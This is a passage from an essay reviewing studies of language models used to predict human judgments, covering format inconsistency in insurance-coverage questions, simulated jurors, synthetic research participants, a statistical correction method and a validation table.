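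Of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute (15 × 138), only nine produced the same conclusion in every format. Three models each gave the same answer to the basic yes-or-no question in every dispute. For the fine-tuned version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, adding "not" to the statement it was asked to agree with changed the rate at which it found coverage by 46 percentage points.

Agreement across all nine formats is a strict standard. One format asks whether the model disagrees that someone is not covered, which can confuse people too. GPT-4 gave the same conclusion in at least seven formats for 125 of the 138 disputes, so it was much more consistent than the headline result suggests. But even with the four most troublesome formats removed, the models' answers agreed across the other five only a third of the time.

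Even occasional changes matter in court, because a lawyer can try several formats and report only the one that helps. In 133 of the 138 disputes (96%), at least one of GPT-4's nine answers disagreed with the others, so someone who knew all nine could have found support for either side. A judge might notice an oddly worded question, but would have more trouble noticing that the lawyer had swapped "yes" and "no".

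GPT-4 also matched people best, with an R² of 0.60 on the basic question. This means that a straight-line prediction from its answers accounts for 60% of the variation in human answers, equivalent to a correlation of about .77. With a cut-off chosen using the human data, GPT-4's answers predicted the majority view in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

The errors could be large. In one dispute, a paint-filled bathtub cracked and damaged the walls of a house insured against a sudden "flow of water". Only 17% of people thought the policy covered this, while GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage. Purushothama and colleagues conclude that a tool that errs one time in six is not good enough for interpreting legal texts.

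Their results do not show how well the leading models of 2026 would do. Apart from GPT-4, they tested open models with at most 70 billion parameters and little training beyond predicting text and following instructions. They chose these models to test the claim that learning from vast amounts of text is enough, and the results count strongly against it. Newer models may be steadier, but anyone who wants to rely on one in court should repeat the test on that model.

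Arbel proposes that courts disclose the model, prompt and personas, and that both sides be able to challenge them or offer alternatives, perhaps under the federal rule on court-appointed experts. These safeguards would work better if the parties agreed on several formats before seeing any answers, because disclosing only the final prompt would not reveal how many others a lawyer had tried.

### Simulated jurors

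Lawyers sometimes use mock trials, which can cost more than $50,000, to learn how a jury might react. Arbel hopes that simulated jurors could give poorer litigants a rough substitute. The experiment by Sun and colleagues shows why a lawyer would have to test the particular prediction she needs.

They varied the defendant's race and social status, the number of allegations against him, and the delay before the accuser reported the assault. Three models gave 2,304 independent sets of answers. On average, they put the probability of guilt at 63.56%, compared with 58.82% for people in the earlier study. But they returned guilty verdicts 21% of the time, while people did so 49% of the time. The models apparently had a higher threshold of probable guilt for convicting than people did.

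The simulated verdicts would have made a defence lawyer far too optimistic, while the probabilities would have made her slightly too pessimistic. The models' responses correctly showed that five allegations are more damaging than one. But the models also rated guilt as more likely when the delay in reporting was shorter, and delay had little effect on people. A lawyer who relied on the models might have built her case around the delay, which jurors would mostly ignore.

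Agreement with mock jurors would not be enough to predict the verdict in a real trial. Real jurors hear witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another before they vote. A tool for predicting their verdicts would need to be validated against the verdicts of juries that had deliberated in the same kind of case and under the same law.

### Replacing research participants

The argument for replacing human research participants with language models grew out of close matches between the two groups' average ratings. Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2023 that an early GPT model's moral judgments correlated at .95 with people's. Arbel cites an article in *Science* that suggested language models might "supplant human participants for data collection". Supporters point out that models are cheap and fast, and make studies easy to repeat.

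Almeida and colleagues advise caution because the models they tested exaggerated effects and lacked the disagreement found among people. An effect that looks large among simulated participants may therefore be small or absent among people.

Using models to prepare a study is less risky. They can help a researcher spot a confusing question or choose between 50 draft stories before paying anyone to read them. A bad prediction would waste some effort, but nobody would publish it as a finding about people. The researcher should still test a few of the rejected stories on people, because a model that misses surprising effects would screen out the most interesting ones.

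There is also a middle course between using models for preparation and replacing people entirely. Suppose a researcher wants to know the average difference between two versions across 1,000 stories, but can afford human answers for only 20. Let M be the model's difference for a story and H the human one. She can calculate

estimate = average of M over all 1,000 stories + average of (H − M) over the 20 stories.

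The second part corrects the model's average error. If the 20 stories are a random sample, the standard error is roughly

SE = √[Var(M) / 1,000 + Var(H − M) / 20].

Suppose that H and M both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of .77, the figure for GPT-4's best result on insurance disputes. The standard error is then about 0.15, compared with 0.22 for the 20 human results alone. Adding the model's answers improves the estimate about as much as testing 22 more stories with human participants. With a correlation of .3, the standard error rises to 0.27, so adding the model makes the estimate less precise. In this example, the model helps only if the correlation is a little over .5, and the researcher needs human data to check whether it is.

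This method improves an estimate of what people say, but it cannot show why they say it. Psychologists need evidence about people to explain that, because a process found in a model may have no human counterpart.

### What each use has to check

| Use | What the model has to get right | Validation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing draft stories for a study | Which stories are likely to show a difference | Human answers to a sample of chosen and rejected stories |
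| Screening labels and disclosures | The direction of a difference in understanding | Recent surveys on similar labels, including some that misled nobody |
| Checking a judge's claim about what any reasonable person would think | The size of the minority view | Surveys of the relevant group, and stable results across formats agreed in advance |
| Predicting a jury's decision | Verdict rates and the effects of particular facts | Verdicts of deliberating juries in similar cases |
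| Estimating an effect in people | Size and level, and spread if disagreement matters | A random sample of the same stories with human participants |
| Explaining human judgment | The process behind the answers | Experiments on people, with interventions in the model to test whether its process is similar |

When a model is used on a question that concerns a minority, answers from people in that group are also needed. Arbel warns that models favour common opinions and become less accurate as a persona combines more characteristics. A model might accurately predict how the average consumer understands a debt collector's letter but misjudge how elderly immigrants understand it. Combining several models may not help, because their errors overlap.

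Validation also goes out of date, because a company can change a model without changing its name, and public attitudes can shift while the model stays the same. A court or agency that uses a model regularly would have to keep a set of unpublished test questions, put them to new human participants from time to time, and stop relying on the model when its errors grew too large for the decision at hand.
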